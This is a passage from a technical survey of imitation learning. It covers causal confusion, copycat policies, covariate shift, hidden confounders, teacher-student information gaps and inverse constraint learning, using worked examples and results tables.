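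On MountainCar and Hopper, trial runs identified the correct inputs and recovered most of the lost reward within tens of episodes. Expert queries also identified the correct inputs, and earned more reward than DAgger with the same number of queries. DAgger needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to catch up. Expert queries did not work on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues suspect this is because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect stand-in for scoring well. Trial runs did work on those games, though in Enduro they did not recover all of the lost reward.

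De Haan and colleagues recommend trial runs for cases in which a human driver can't be put into dangerous situations to answer queries. However, some of the masks in a trial are wrong, and a policy that watches only the brake light has to drive the car before it can receive a low score. Without a good simulator, the trials endanger the test vehicle instead of the expert.

Masking also requires inputs that separate causes from everything else. Individual pixels don't do this, so for the games another network first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers meant to describe separate features of the scene. When de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's inputs together, the reward after expert queries fell from −140 to −165. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) doesn't require a fully separated representation, but still assumes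 that each input describes the same part of the scene at every step.

### The objection that nothing was hidden

Jonathan Spencer and colleagues, in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, deny that these failures are causal. De Haan and colleagues call the past a confounder, meaning a common cause that makes two things correlate. But in de Haan and colleagues' tests, the learner could see everything that influenced the expert's action, and a confounder does no harm if the learner can account for every factor through which it affects the action.

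The table of 200 frames makes the point concrete. Given both the pedestrian and the light, the driver's action is certain, and it would be the same if an experimenter had arranged the scene:

$$p(\text{brake} \mid \text{pedestrian}, \text{light}) = p(\text{brake} \mid do(\text{pedestrian}, \text{light}))$$

The gap between 95% and 10% appears only when you look at the light alone. All four combinations occur in the log, so with enough data and a flexible enough policy, plain cloning would learn to brake for pedestrians. Both sides are right about the quantity they consider, but they disagree about why a real learner ends up relying on the light.

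Spencer and colleagues blame this copying on limited data or a limited policy. Suppose pedestrians are hard to see and a network misjudges whether one is present in 5% of frames. If the policy has to follow either the pedestrian or the brake light, following the light gives an error of 1% and following the pedestrian gives 5%, so training favors the light. In operation, the policy's mistakes feed back into its input, because failing to brake keeps the light off, which leads to another failure to brake. In their view, this is ordinary covariate shift made severe by feedback.

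They measure the shift with a density ratio: how often the learner is in a given state, divided by how often the expert is. In the example, the driver spends 1 frame in 200 with a pedestrian ahead and the light off. A car that never brakes spends 20 frames in 200 there, assuming that pedestrians appear just as often and for just as long. The ratio is 20. If $C$ is the largest such ratio over all states, a cloned policy with error rate $\varepsilon$ on the expert's states satisfies

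$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \min(TCu\varepsilon,\; T^2\varepsilon)$$

where $u$ is again the limit on what one wrong action can cost. With $\varepsilon$ at 1% and each disagreement costing 1, the bound allows errors in up to 20% of frames. The car that follows the light is actually wrong in 10%.

Three regimes follow from this.

- **Easy.** The learner's policy class contains the expert's policy. More data drives the error to zero, and no special method is necessary. (Foster and colleagues' guarantee, in the previous section, belongs here. A learner that had to match every recorded action would reject the brake-light rule at the first braking in the log.)
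- **Middle, or "Goldilocks".** The class does not contain the expert's policy, but the expert visits every state that the learner will reach, at least occasionally, so $C$ is finite.
- **Hard.** The class does not contain the expert's policy, and the learner reaches states that the expert never visits. $C$ is infinite, the error can grow with $T^2$, and only further queries to the expert can prevent that.

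For the middle regime they propose ALICE, a family of methods that needs a simulator but no further help from the expert. The simplest member runs the learner in the simulator to see where it goes, and then counts each recorded state in proportion to its density ratio. The single frame with a pedestrian and no light now counts 20 times, and the frames with the light on count for nothing, because the car never turns it on. The weighted error of the brake-light rule becomes 20/200, or 10%, which is its true error rate on the road. The pedestrian rule, at 5%, now wins. A new policy visits different states, so the method repeats these steps and keeps the losses from every round. The guarantee is

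$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + Tu(\varepsilon + \gamma)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is now the weighted error and $\gamma$ the error in estimating the ratio. Spencer and colleagues did not show ALICE beating cloning in practice, because their benchmarks left cloning little room to improve.

Like Wald's reweighting, this cannot help with states that have no records, so a learner that drifts close to the drop on the mountain road is in the hard regime. Even in the brake-light example, it depends on one frame in 200, and that frame would be missing if the driver slowed down well before anyone stepped into the road.

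They also reran cloning with the previous action added, using 25 demonstrations per task. On MountainCar, where de Haan and colleagues had found that adding the previous action clearly hurt performance, it did not lower the average reward, which was −105.4 with the previous action, −107.8 without it and −99.6 for the expert. This suggests that the original failure was partly due to how well the networks were trained. The average fell from 5,349 to 4,451 on a simulated two-legged walker and from 3,353 to 2,919 on a four-legged one, but the spread between runs was larger than either drop.

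Spencer and colleagues concede that cloning can fail even with unlimited data if the learner's inputs lack something that influenced the expert.

### What the dispute changes in practice

Someone who accepts the causal diagnosis will look for inputs to hide from the policy. If the problem is covariate shift, it is better to keep the inputs and either collect more examples of the rare states or reweight the existing ones. Spencer and colleagues note that a policy often needs one such input, its previous action, to control a machine smoothly.

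In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) trained a policy on about 5.5 million frames to fly a simulated drone through forests. Its median error on held-out expert frames was 0.02 meters per second, yet it failed all 60 test missions. When Lee swapped single inputs between frames, replacing the image or the goal changed the policy's command by 0.01 meters per second, while replacing the last command it had sent changed it by 0.85. The policy was steering almost entirely by its own previous command. When Lee withheld that input, the policy copied the measured velocity instead, so hiding an input is not enough if another one carries nearly the same information. Expert corrections in the states the drone reached brought the first successes, but did not end the copying on expert frames.

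The most direct evidence that coverage is the bottleneck comes from *BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026). In one of its simulated tasks, a robot enters a fixed seven-digit password on buttons whose positions change from episode to episode, so it has to remember how many it has pressed. The researchers added what should have been an ideal training target, predicting that number from the history of images. Predictions improved on unseen expert episodes, but on the robot's own episodes their accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the task success rate fell from 56% to 19%. The features that revealed the count in expert histories no longer did so in histories with hesitations and missed buttons. The demonstrations contained few such histories, and the added target did not make up for their absence.

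Sobol Mark and colleagues nevertheless chose to remove inputs. A vision-language model picks out a few key moments, such as each press of a button, and the policy receives only those moments and the current image, so a clumsy episode and a smooth one give it much the same input. This improves coverage without new demonstrations, but somebody has to know in advance which events matter. Longer action chunks also helped. In the password task, the error in reading the count was 7.2 times as high in the robot's own episodes as in expert episodes when the policy predicted 10 actions at a time, and 2.9 times as high when it predicted 50.

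Under either diagnosis, a low error on held-out demonstrations is no evidence that the policy relies on the causes of the expert's decisions. Lee's swap test needs no new demonstrations or flights and would have exposed the problem before the first of the 60 missions.

### Removing the previous action from the features

Wen, Lin and colleagues had already given this kind of copying a name. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020), they define the copycat problem as a policy's tendency to predict the expert's previous action instead of the next one. They expect it when the expert's actions change slowly and the policy can work out past actions from what it sees. Two consecutive video frames are usually enough for that. (Driving researchers know a version of it as the inertia problem, in which a stopped car stays stopped.)

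Researchers tested how well a cloned policy's earlier actions predict its next one. They trained policies to imitate experts in six simulated robot tasks, using pairs of consecutive observations as input. They then used a separate small network to predict each action from the previous nine. Its predictions were more accurate for the cloned policies than for the experts in all six tasks. In the Hopper task, the squared error was 0.0011 for the clone's actions and 0.0086 for the expert's. Some cloned policies for running robots never started moving from rest.

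Wen and colleagues' fix uses only recorded demonstrations. An encoder network turns the observations into features, and a decoder predicts the next action from them. A third network, the adversary, is trained to recover the previous action from the features, while the encoder is trained to make that recovery fail. On its own, this training would remove useful information, because the next action usually resembles the previous one. To prevent this, they also give the adversary the correct next action, so the encoder is trained to remove only the information about the previous action that can't be inferred from the next one. They also penalize the total amount of information in the features.

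The table compares average rewards. De Haan and colleagues' method had 100 interactions with the environment.

| Task | Cloning | With adversary | Mask search | DAgger, 100 queries | DAgger, 1,000 queries | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,750 | 2,150 | Could not run | 2,090 | 2,240 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 293 | 1,086 | 145 | 978 | 1,120 | 1,780 |
| Walker2d | 592 | 1,296 | 474 | 701 | 2,170 | 2,428 |
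| HalfCheetah | 820 | 1,250 | 714 | 1,080 | 1,270 | 1,336 |

So on these tasks the adversary helped at least as much as 100 expert queries, without using the expert or the environment. Every method failed on a simulated humanoid, with rewards below 820 against the expert's 4,963. Wen and colleagues attribute the mask search's poor results to its need for separated inputs, which it could not learn here.

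On Hopper, a version with the adversary but without the information penalty had more than ten times the error of plain cloning on held-out expert actions, yet earned more than twice the reward. Choosing between the two by held-out error would therefore select the policy that earned less reward.

The method requires knowing beforehand that the previous action is the source of the problem, and Wen and colleagues report no significant improvement when the policy works from images. Marking where a human expert looks does not fill this gap, at least in *GABRIL* (2025), a method that was not designed to address copying over time.

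Newer kinds of policy can also depend too little on their past actions. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, repeated the predictability measurement on three robot-arm tasks. Policies that output a single best guess were more repetitive than the experts. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers, depended on their past actions far less than the experts did. Torne and colleagues therefore trained diffusion policies to predict past actions as well as future ones, nearly the reverse of what Wen and colleagues did, and performance improved. Sobol Mark and colleagues found that this training helps only on some tasks. Policies that generate actions from noise can still copy. Lee's drone policy works in a closely related way and copied heavily, probably because its last command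 was a direct input. It seems wise to measure whether a policy depends too much or too little on its past actions before choosing a remedy.

### Varied starting states

Variables in the middle of an episode share a past, so almost any two of them will be correlated. If the starting state can be chosen at random, the start of the episode avoids this problem. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, use random starting states to find misleading inputs without needing a reward, an expert to query or a known causal graph.

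Their procedure first trains a network on episodes with random actions to compress images into a few separate features. The expert then demonstrates the task from many randomly chosen starting states. For each feature, a statistical test checks whether any variable in the starting state is related both to the feature's first value and to one of the expert's first few actions. The procedure masks the features that fail this test, then trains the policy by ordinary cloning. A brake light would be masked because a car can start with its light on or off wherever the pedestrians are, so the light's first value is unrelated to the scene.

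Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited demonstrations, the procedure never masks a feature the expert uses, though it may leave in some misleading ones. The proof assumes the expert follows the same rule at every step and bases its actions only on features that reflect the true state of the system.

Pfrommer and colleagues tested masking on balancing a pole on a cart and on moving a two-jointed arm to a target. In both tasks, a colored mark in the corner of the image showed the expert's previous action, and masked policies did much better than plain cloning. They came close to policies trained with the corner painted over by hand on the pole task, but a gap remained on the arm task, which the researchers think is because the features were imperfectly separated.

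With careful experts, the difficulty is in choosing the starting states. The proof requires that every possible state have some chance of being the start, which on the mountain road would include states half a meter from the drop with the car already sliding. A safer range of starts may well be enough to show that a brake light is a sign of the decision and not a cause, since the light is unrelated to the car's position on the road, but the proof would not guarantee this.

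### A correction module that sees too much

In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) train a small module to correct a large pretrained robot policy, which they leave unchanged. A human operator takes over when the policy is about to fail. The module learns from these takeovers to output the difference between the operator's action $a_h$ and the action $a_b$ that the base policy would have taken. The robot executes the sum of the base action and this correction.

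It seems natural to show the module the action it is supposed to correct. Guo and colleagues prove that this defeats the purpose. Let $\Delta(a_b, o)$ be the module's output, where $o$ stands for the images and the robot's state. Its error on a training example is

$$\Delta(a_b, o) - (a_h - a_b) = \big(a_b + \Delta(a_b, o)\big) - a_h$$

The right-hand side is the error of a policy $f = a_b + \Delta$ that tries to predict the operator's action directly. Because the base action $a_b$ is among the inputs, each $f$ corresponds to exactly one $\Delta$, and vice versa. Learning the correction $\Delta$ is therefore the same problem as cloning the operator, with the same best solutions. The module can cancel the base action by copying it from its input with the sign reversed, and it must then learn the whole task from a handful of takeovers.

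Guo and colleagues conclude that the module should not receive the base action, but the theorem alone does not quite establish this. If the base action is a fixed function of the same images and robot state, a sufficiently powerful module could compute it from them and cancel it just as well, so the proof would still hold without the extra input. Removing that input presumably helps because the module is small, and copying a number from the input is much easier than reconstructing a large model's output from pixels. Their training also penalizes large corrections, which should itself discourage cancellation, but the theorem does not include this penalty.

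The claim therefore depends largely on the experiments. In the most prominent one, a real robot arm tried to insert three types of plug into a power strip, ten times each. The base policy succeeded 10.0% of the time. When Guo and colleagues used two hours of human takeovers to retrain that policy, it succeeded 20.0% of the time, while the complete system succeeded 53.3% of the time with the same two hours. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the missing input, because the complete system also adjusts the training labels to the base policy's speed and weights the cameras.

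The test that does isolate it used a different task, placing a soft thermal pad on a target, and took place in simulation.

| Version | Success rate | Overlap with the target area |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy alone | 57.5% | 39.3% |
| Complete system | 95.0% | 80.4% |
| Complete system, with the base action as an input | 40.0% | 50.9% |
| Complete system, without the speed adjustment | 77.5% | 47.3% |
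| Complete system, without the camera weighting | 90.0% | 64.8% |

When the module was given the base action, the success rate fell by 55 percentage points, to below the rate with no module, although the pad's average overlap with the target was still better than the base policy's. In many of the failed attempts, the gripper hovered over the target and made small movements back and forth until time ran out. The successful version still receives one number derived from the base action, which gives the length of the base policy's planned step but not its direction.

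## When the expert acted on information the learner cannot see

A network that learned to brake when its dashboard light came on could have learned to brake for pedestrians instead, because the camera recorded them. Sometimes the learner's inputs don't include the reason for the expert's action. If the missing factor influenced both the action and the outcome, it is an unobserved confounder.

*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) describes a drone that films highway traffic from above. The footage shows the cars' positions and speeds but not their tail lights, which the drivers watch. In a simplified version, every quantity has two values, and the right action depends on both the light and the traffic. The drivers always choose correctly, but from above they seem to choose at random, accelerating half the time whatever the traffic looks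 like. Any policy with only the drone's view, including one that copies those frequencies, is right half the time, however much footage it learns from.

### When imitation is still possible

Zhang and colleagues worked out when a learner with fewer inputs than the expert can still match the expert's results. They assume the causal graph is known, including the hidden factors. Cloning the expert from a set of visible inputs alone is enough if, once those inputs are known, the only remaining connection between the expert's action and the outcome is the action's own effect. If no such set exists, the graph and the logged inputs cannot guarantee a match.

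For example, suppose the tail light influenced the drivers but made no difference to the outcome. The learner could then do as well as the drivers by choosing actions at random, at the same frequencies as they did. Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, describe another case where the learner can match the expert. A driver reacts to car horns, which a learner without a microphone cannot hear. If the horns depend only on where the surrounding cars are, a learner with cameras on all sides can work out the driver's response from the cars' positions. Without the side cameras, the learner in their example is right half the time, while the driver is always right.

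Kumor and colleagues also extend the condition to sequences of actions. Their check starts with the last action and works backward, assuming at each step that the learner already handles the later ones. An early action that the learner cannot copy may not matter if later actions cancel its effect.

When the condition fails, the numbers in the log can still help. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a hidden factor influences both action and outcome, but the action affects the outcome only through an intermediate step that the log records. One can then calculate what each action would achieve by itself. The expert succeeds 82% of the time, and so does a policy that always takes the expert's more common action. A plain clone would succeed only about 70% of the time, because its choices of the other action no longer depend on the hidden factor. The log must contain every relevant combination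 of action and intermediate step for this calculation to work, and a careful expert's log is likely to lack the dangerous ones.

### A choice between two routes

An additional input can make the learner perform worse even when imitation is possible. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) show this in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* with an example small enough to calculate by hand.

An agent at a junction chooses between two routes. The exposed route succeeds in calm weather and fails in wind. The sheltered route succeeds three times in four, whatever the weather. During the demonstrations the wind blows on a quarter of the trips, and nobody can observe it. Both routes therefore succeed 75% of the time as far as the expert can tell, and it takes whichever one it is facing. On two thirds of trips, that is the sheltered one. The learner cannot see which way it is facing, but it has a compass,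 whose reading the wind reverses. (In the original, the goal can also be on either side of the junction, which does not change the numbers below.)

| Route the expert faces and takes | Weather | Compass points to | Trips in 12, demonstrations | Trips in 12, after the wind picks up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheltered | Calm | Sheltered | 6 | 2 |
| Sheltered | Windy | Exposed | 2 | 6 |
| Exposed | Calm | Exposed | 3 | 1 |
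| Exposed | Windy | Sheltered | 1 | 3 |

In the demonstrations, the compass points to the sheltered route on 7 of 12 trips, and the expert takes that route on 6 of them. It points to the exposed route on the other 5, and the expert takes that route on 3. The compass predicts the expert's choice well, so a cloned policy will use it.

The expert's choice has nothing to do with the wind. A policy that follows the compass, however, takes the exposed route on a third of calm trips and on two thirds of windy ones, when it is certain to fail. It succeeds on 5/6 of calm trips and 1/4 of windy ones. With wind on a quarter of trips, and then on three quarters, its success rate is

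$$\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac56+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14\approx 0.688 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac14\cdot\tfrac56+\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac14\approx 0.396$$

| Policy | Wind on 1/4 of trips | Wind on 3/4 of trips |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.750 | 0.583 |
| Ignores the compass, copies the expert's frequencies | 0.750 | 0.583 |
| Ignores the compass, always takes the expert's more common route | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Uses the compass, copies the expert's frequencies | 0.721 | 0.517 |
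| Uses the compass, always takes the likelier route | 0.688 | 0.396 |

The damage is easy to miss under training conditions. It would take about 3,700 test trips with each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 0.721 and 0.750 at the 5% significance level.

The policy in the third row beats the expert in strong wind only by luck. If the expert had faced the exposed route on two thirds of trips, the same method would always take that route and would succeed only a quarter of the time in strong wind.

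Tagor and colleagues prove that reweighting the demonstrations cannot repair the compass policies. When the compass points to the sheltered route, "sheltered" is the best prediction of the expert's choice, however much weight those trips receive. The same holds for the other reading. The proof covers several methods designed to withstand covariate shift, and the density-ratio weights that Spencer and colleagues use have the same form. Every combination of inputs and actions already occurs in the data, so there is also no gap in coverage to fill. The relation between the compass reading and the expert's choice is what changes. After the wind picks up, the expert would take the sheltered route on only 2 of the 5 trips on which the compass points to it, down from 6 of 7. More demonstrations from the old conditions would only make the estimate of 6 in 7 more precise.

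### From one junction to a maze

Zhang and colleagues had already found a similar effect in a simulated highway test. The distribution of their imitator's results almost exactly matched the expert's (a distance of 0.0018) when the imitator saw only the car in front, but the distance between the two distributions rose to 0.2937 when it also saw a neighboring car's braking.

In 2026, Tagor and colleagues made the choice of inputs practical for long tasks. Kumor and colleagues' check took 4.1 hours for 2,000 steps, and the list of inputs grows with every step. The 2026 method solves the problem in seconds for a window of a few steps and reuses the answer throughout. Tagor and colleagues prove that this is valid if no influence, hidden or visible, reaches back further than the window.

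A clone with the right inputs can still drift away from the states the expert visited, so they also replaced cloning with two methods that let the learner practice in the environment. SQIL assigns a reward of 1 to the expert's recorded steps and 0 to the learner's own, then applies reinforcement learning. IQ-Learn estimates the long-term action values that would explain the expert's choices.

They tested these methods in simulation on a four-legged robot in a maze and on a humanoid. Wind pushed the four-legged robot and disturbed its compass, while tremors disturbed the humanoid's vibration sensor. The wind and tremors changed after training. The table gives success rates in percent.

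| Task | Expert | Cloning, all inputs | SQIL, all inputs | Cloning, chosen inputs | SQIL, chosen inputs | IQ-Learn, chosen inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged, medium maze | 87.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 77.9 | 90.7 | 84.3 |
| Four-legged, large maze | 55.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 39.8 | 45.0 | 58.9 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8 | 5.4 | 0.1 | 10.4 | 24.7 | 19.1 |
| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 |

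Before the change, the practicing methods earned about as much reward with all the inputs as with the chosen ones, and sometimes more. The compass carries useful information, which the learner loses by discarding it. With the compass disturbance at 15% of full strength, SQIL reached 80.2% in the medium maze with all inputs, close to the 86.5% with the chosen inputs. One older method did better with the compass than without it.

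The main obstacle is that someone must know the causal graph. If an engineer forgets an arrow from a hidden factor to the action, the method may select a harmful input. In the mazes, the robot's hidden orientation also breaks the strict condition for imitation, so the theory does not guarantee the good experimental results there.

### Hidden context that changes

In some applications, the learner will see the missing factor once deployed, but the demonstration log omits it. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can be just as bad as never seeing the factor if its distribution has changed since the demonstrations.

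Their smallest example can be restated with a hospital ward. Patients wear red or blue wristbands, and each of two meals, soup and pasta, is safe for only one color. A nurse who knows the rule serves soup to 70% of patients and pasta to 30%, and the log records the meals but not the wristbands. Either 70% of the patients wore red and red means soup, or 30% wore red and red means pasta. A robot that takes over from the nurse can see the wristbands. If it knows that the mix of patients is still the same, and 70% now wear red, it can infer the rule. If the mix may have changed, the log fits both rules equally well, and following the wrong one would give every patient the unsafe meal.

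Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that such pairs of experts exist whenever the hidden context doesn't affect how the world moves from state to state and has at least as many values as there are actions. The two experts leave the same log, yet one expert's best policy can be the worst possible by the other's standard. In a simulated recommender system, imitation from 100 expert trajectories was optimal when the mix of users stayed the same but catastrophic when the mix was reversed, even though the imitation objective still indicated success. Clinical records carry a similar risk, since doctors often base treatment on observations that nobody wrote down.

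The problem is easier when the context changes how the world responds but not what counts as success. For this case, Tennenholtz and colleagues state a theorem that any deterministic policy which reproduces the expert's overall frequencies of states and actions is optimal. In a grid of four rooms, a learner whose demonstrations omitted the positions of the walls did about equally well whether or not the distribution of walls had changed. The theorem seems too strong as stated, because matching frequencies guarantees only the reward that the expert earned on its own mix of contexts. If half of the recorded mazes had no route to the goal and all the new ones do, a learner could match the expert's frequencies while failing in half of the new mazes.

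The expert data becomes usable again when the learner also has a reward signal. Their algorithm resamples whole expert trajectories in the proportions that best match the learner's current behavior, then uses the result to guide reinforcement learning. In four simulated care tasks, such as feeding and dressing a patient, adding expert data generally improved on reinforcement learning alone, and resampling could improve results considerably more when the shift was large.

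### An expert who never needs to look

The demonstrations also contain no examples of searching for hazards, because an expert who already knows where a hazard is has no need to look for it.

If there is a rockfall ahead on the mountain road in fog, drivers who have heard on the radio whether to pass it on the left or the right can do so without slowing down. A learner without a radio receives the same gray images in both cases, paired with steering left half the time and right the other half. The average of these steering angles minimizes the squared error, but it leads straight into the rocks. It would be sensible for the learner to slow down and find out which side is clear, but no driver ever demonstrated this.

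Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the difference between the teacher's policy and the one its student learns the imitation gap. If $f(s)$ is the part of the state $s$ that the student can see, they prove that ideal imitation gives

$$\pi^{\text{IL}}(o) = E\big[\pi^{\text{teach}}(S) \,\big|\, f(S) = o\big]$$

so the student averages the teacher's actions over all the states that look the same to it.

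In one of their examples, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there. A student that sees only nearby squares learns to step left or right with equal probability until an end comes into view. If the ends are 10 steps away and the student sees one square ahead, it needs 91 steps on average to reach the goal. Walking to one end and turning back if the goal isn't there takes 19 on average, but the teacher never demonstrates turning back because it already knows where the goal is.

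Their remedy, ADVISOR, imitates the teacher only where the student could in principle reproduce its action, and uses reinforcement learning elsewhere. A second output of the student's network, $\pi^{\text{aux}}$, learns by pure imitation. The weight on imitation in state $s$ is

$$w(s) = e^{-\alpha\, d(\pi^{\text{teach}}(s),\; \pi^{\text{aux}}(s))}$$

where $d$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the weight falls. The reward-based loss gets the remaining $1 - w(s)$. In the middle of the corridor the teacher is certain and the imitator is at 50%, so $d$ is $\log 2$. With $\alpha = 4$, imitation gets a weight of 1/16 there, and close to 1 once the goal is in view.

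One test was a game with several unlocked doors, most of which carried a penalty, and one safe door that opened with a secret code. The teacher knew which unlocked door held the prize, so it never demonstrated the code. Imitation scored −0.59, reinforcement learning 0 and ADVISOR 1. When the task was to navigate to a given point in realistic 3D buildings, ADVISOR succeeded 88.2% of the time, against 79.0% for reinforcement learning and 76.7% for imitation. When the task was to find an object, ADVISOR was well ahead early in training but finished slightly behind reinforcement learning, at 29.9% against 31.6%. ADVISOR also needs a reward and must be able to make mistakes as it learns. In another test the student had to cross rivers of lava, where such mistakes are acceptable only in a simulator.

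### Changing what the expert knows

Several later methods adapt the teacher to the student. *RAIL* (2026) states that the student can match the teacher perfectly if the teacher's action depends only on what the student sees. It also points out that if two situations look alike to the student but the teacher acts differently in them, the imitation loss cannot reach zero. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) tests a teacher that knows the exact positions of some boxes and never has to turn. Its student has a narrow camera view and must keep turning to find the next box. *Racing the Clock* (2026) compares an expert planner that knows where the objects are with one that has to search room by room.

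The same gap occurs in models that answer questions about images. In *Look Before You LEAP* (2026), the teacher receives a crop of the relevant part of the picture, while the student gets the whole picture. The student has to learn when to look closer, where to look and what to answer, but the teacher's examples cover only what to answer.

Human experts can also work with less information. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) hid part of the task information from the demonstrators, so they had to explore. On real robot peg insertion and on video games, policies cloned from these demonstrations did better on unseen tasks than policies cloned from those of fully informed experts. In their analysis, the error on new tasks scales with $\sqrt{I/m}$, where $I$ is the amount of task information the demonstrator has and $m$ is the number of demonstrated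 tasks, so halving the information helps as much as doubling the tasks. A mistake in peg insertion does little harm, but on the foggy road, some drivers without a radio might hit the rockfall while showing how to search for it.

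## What can be inferred from the things an expert never does

A careful expert can reveal where a hazard is without anyone going near it. If every delivery driver in a town takes a long detour around one street, a newcomer can guess that something is wrong with that street. But if the drivers never enter a certain cul-de-sac because nobody there has ordered anything, their absence doesn't tell the newcomer whether it is safe.

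Inverse constraint learning methods automate this inference. A constraint is a condition that the expert will not violate for any reward. Most of these methods assume that the engineer knows what reward the expert was seeking. They compare the demonstrations with what someone seeking the same reward without constraints would have done, and attribute the difference to constraints. An avoided action is therefore evidence of a constraint only if taking it would have increased the expert's reward.

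On a straight stretch of the mountain road, driving half a meter from the drop saves no distance, so these methods can infer nothing from the fact that nobody does it. On a right-hand bend, cutting the corner toward the drop would shorten the trip slightly, so the fact that drivers don't do it is weak evidence of a hazard.

### A detour in a warehouse

In an invented example, a warehouse has two parallel aisles, north and south, each seven squares long. Three passages, each one square long, connect them at the two ends and in the middle. A forklift driver has to drive from the west end of the south aisle to its east end, which is 6 steps in a straight line. Instead, the driver takes 10 steps, going through the west passage to the north aisle, along that aisle to its east end and back through the east passage.

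Suppose the driver always takes the shortest permitted route. Then at least one of the five squares between the ends of the south aisle must be forbidden. These squares are numbered 1 to 5 from the west, and the middle passage opens onto square 3. Forbidding any one or more of the five squares would explain the detour, so there are 31 possibilities. The trip provides no evidence about the middle passage, because every route through it also takes at least 10 steps.

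On a second trip, the driver starts in the middle of the north aisle, comes down the middle passage and continues east through squares 3, 4 and 5. Those squares must be safe, so at least one of squares 1 and 2 is forbidden. More trips along the whole aisle would not show which, because every route through one of these squares also goes through the other. A delivery to square 2 from the east would show that only square 1 is forbidden.

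Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, turned this process of elimination into an algorithm. Every square on a demonstrated route is safe, and if the expert could physically have taken a route that scored better on the expert's objective, that route contains at least one unsafe square. They tested the algorithm on a grid of 25 squares, which has about 34 million possible forbidden sets. The true forbidden region was U-shaped. Four demonstrations reduced the possibilities to 256 when the algorithm used only the squares the expert visited, and to 3 when it also used the better-scoring routes the expert didn't take. No further demonstration could separate the last three, because no task has a better-scoring route that crosses only one of the two squares still in doubt.

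A long route that scores better than the expert's is weak evidence, since any square on it could be the unsafe one. Chou and colleagues therefore also change short pieces of a demonstration and leave the rest as it was. If changing a single point improves the score, the new point must be unsafe.

They also prove that these methods can identify with certainty only the outer shell of a forbidden region, to a depth of one step of the machine's motion. Any route to the interior must cross the shell, so the shell alone would explain why the expert stayed out.

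### The most likely constraint

Real drivers don't always take the shortest route. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow for this by assuming that the expert's choices are somewhat random but favor high rewards. Under a set of constraints $C$, each legal path $\xi$ with total reward $R(\xi)$ has probability

$$P(\xi \mid C) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}, \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\text{legal } \xi} e^{R(\xi)}$$

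and illegal paths have probability zero. The likelihood of $N$ demonstrations is then

$$\frac{1}{Z(C)^N} \prod_{i=1}^{N} e^{R(\xi_i)}$$

The rewards of the demonstrated paths are fixed, so a constraint can raise the likelihood only by making $Z(C)$ smaller. The best candidate removes the most probability while allowing every demonstrated path.

If each step in the warehouse has a reward of −1 and we leave out routes that double back, the first trip has four possible routes, one with 6 steps and three with 10. Without constraints, the 6-step route has a probability of 94.8% and each 10-step route has a probability of 1.7%.

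| Forbidden square | Probability removed | Probability of the driver's route afterward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1.7% |
| Middle passage | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| 1, 2, 4 or 5 | 96.5% | 50% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 100% |

Square 3 ranks as the most likely constraint because every route except the driver's goes through it. The second trip shows this answer is wrong. With a single demonstration, the most likely constraint can be little more than a guess.

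If any set of states and actions can be a constraint, the most likely constraint is a trivial one that forbids everything the expert did not do. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding constraints one at a time, each covering a single state, action or feature, and stopping when the fit no longer improves by more than a threshold.

One test of the algorithm used 100 simulated demonstrations in a 9-by-9 grid, with the start in the bottom left corner and the goal in the bottom right. The algorithm missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading for that goal would almost never make such a move even if it were allowed. Missing this rule does no harm on that task, but it could on a later one where the move is useful. With fewer than 10 demonstrations and a very low threshold, the algorithm made the opposite mistake and inferred many constraints that did not exist.

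Scobee and Sastry also applied the algorithm to recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They first estimated the reward from people crossing the same floor when it was empty. The algorithm then detected the obstacle, but it marked only some of the squares the obstacle covered and also marked three clear squares.

The method requires demonstrations without violations, because a single trip across a forbidden square rules that square out as a possible constraint. It also assumes that actions have predictable results. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends the method to systems with chance outcomes and also estimates how much risk the expert tolerates. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) builds on the same likelihood, and its method, ICRL, uses a neural network to handle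 continuous states.

The weakest assumption is probably that the reward is known. If the forklift driver went the long way to talk to a colleague, any of these algorithms would infer a hazard in the south aisle. Learning the reward and the constraints together is harder because many combinations of the two can explain the same demonstrations (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*).

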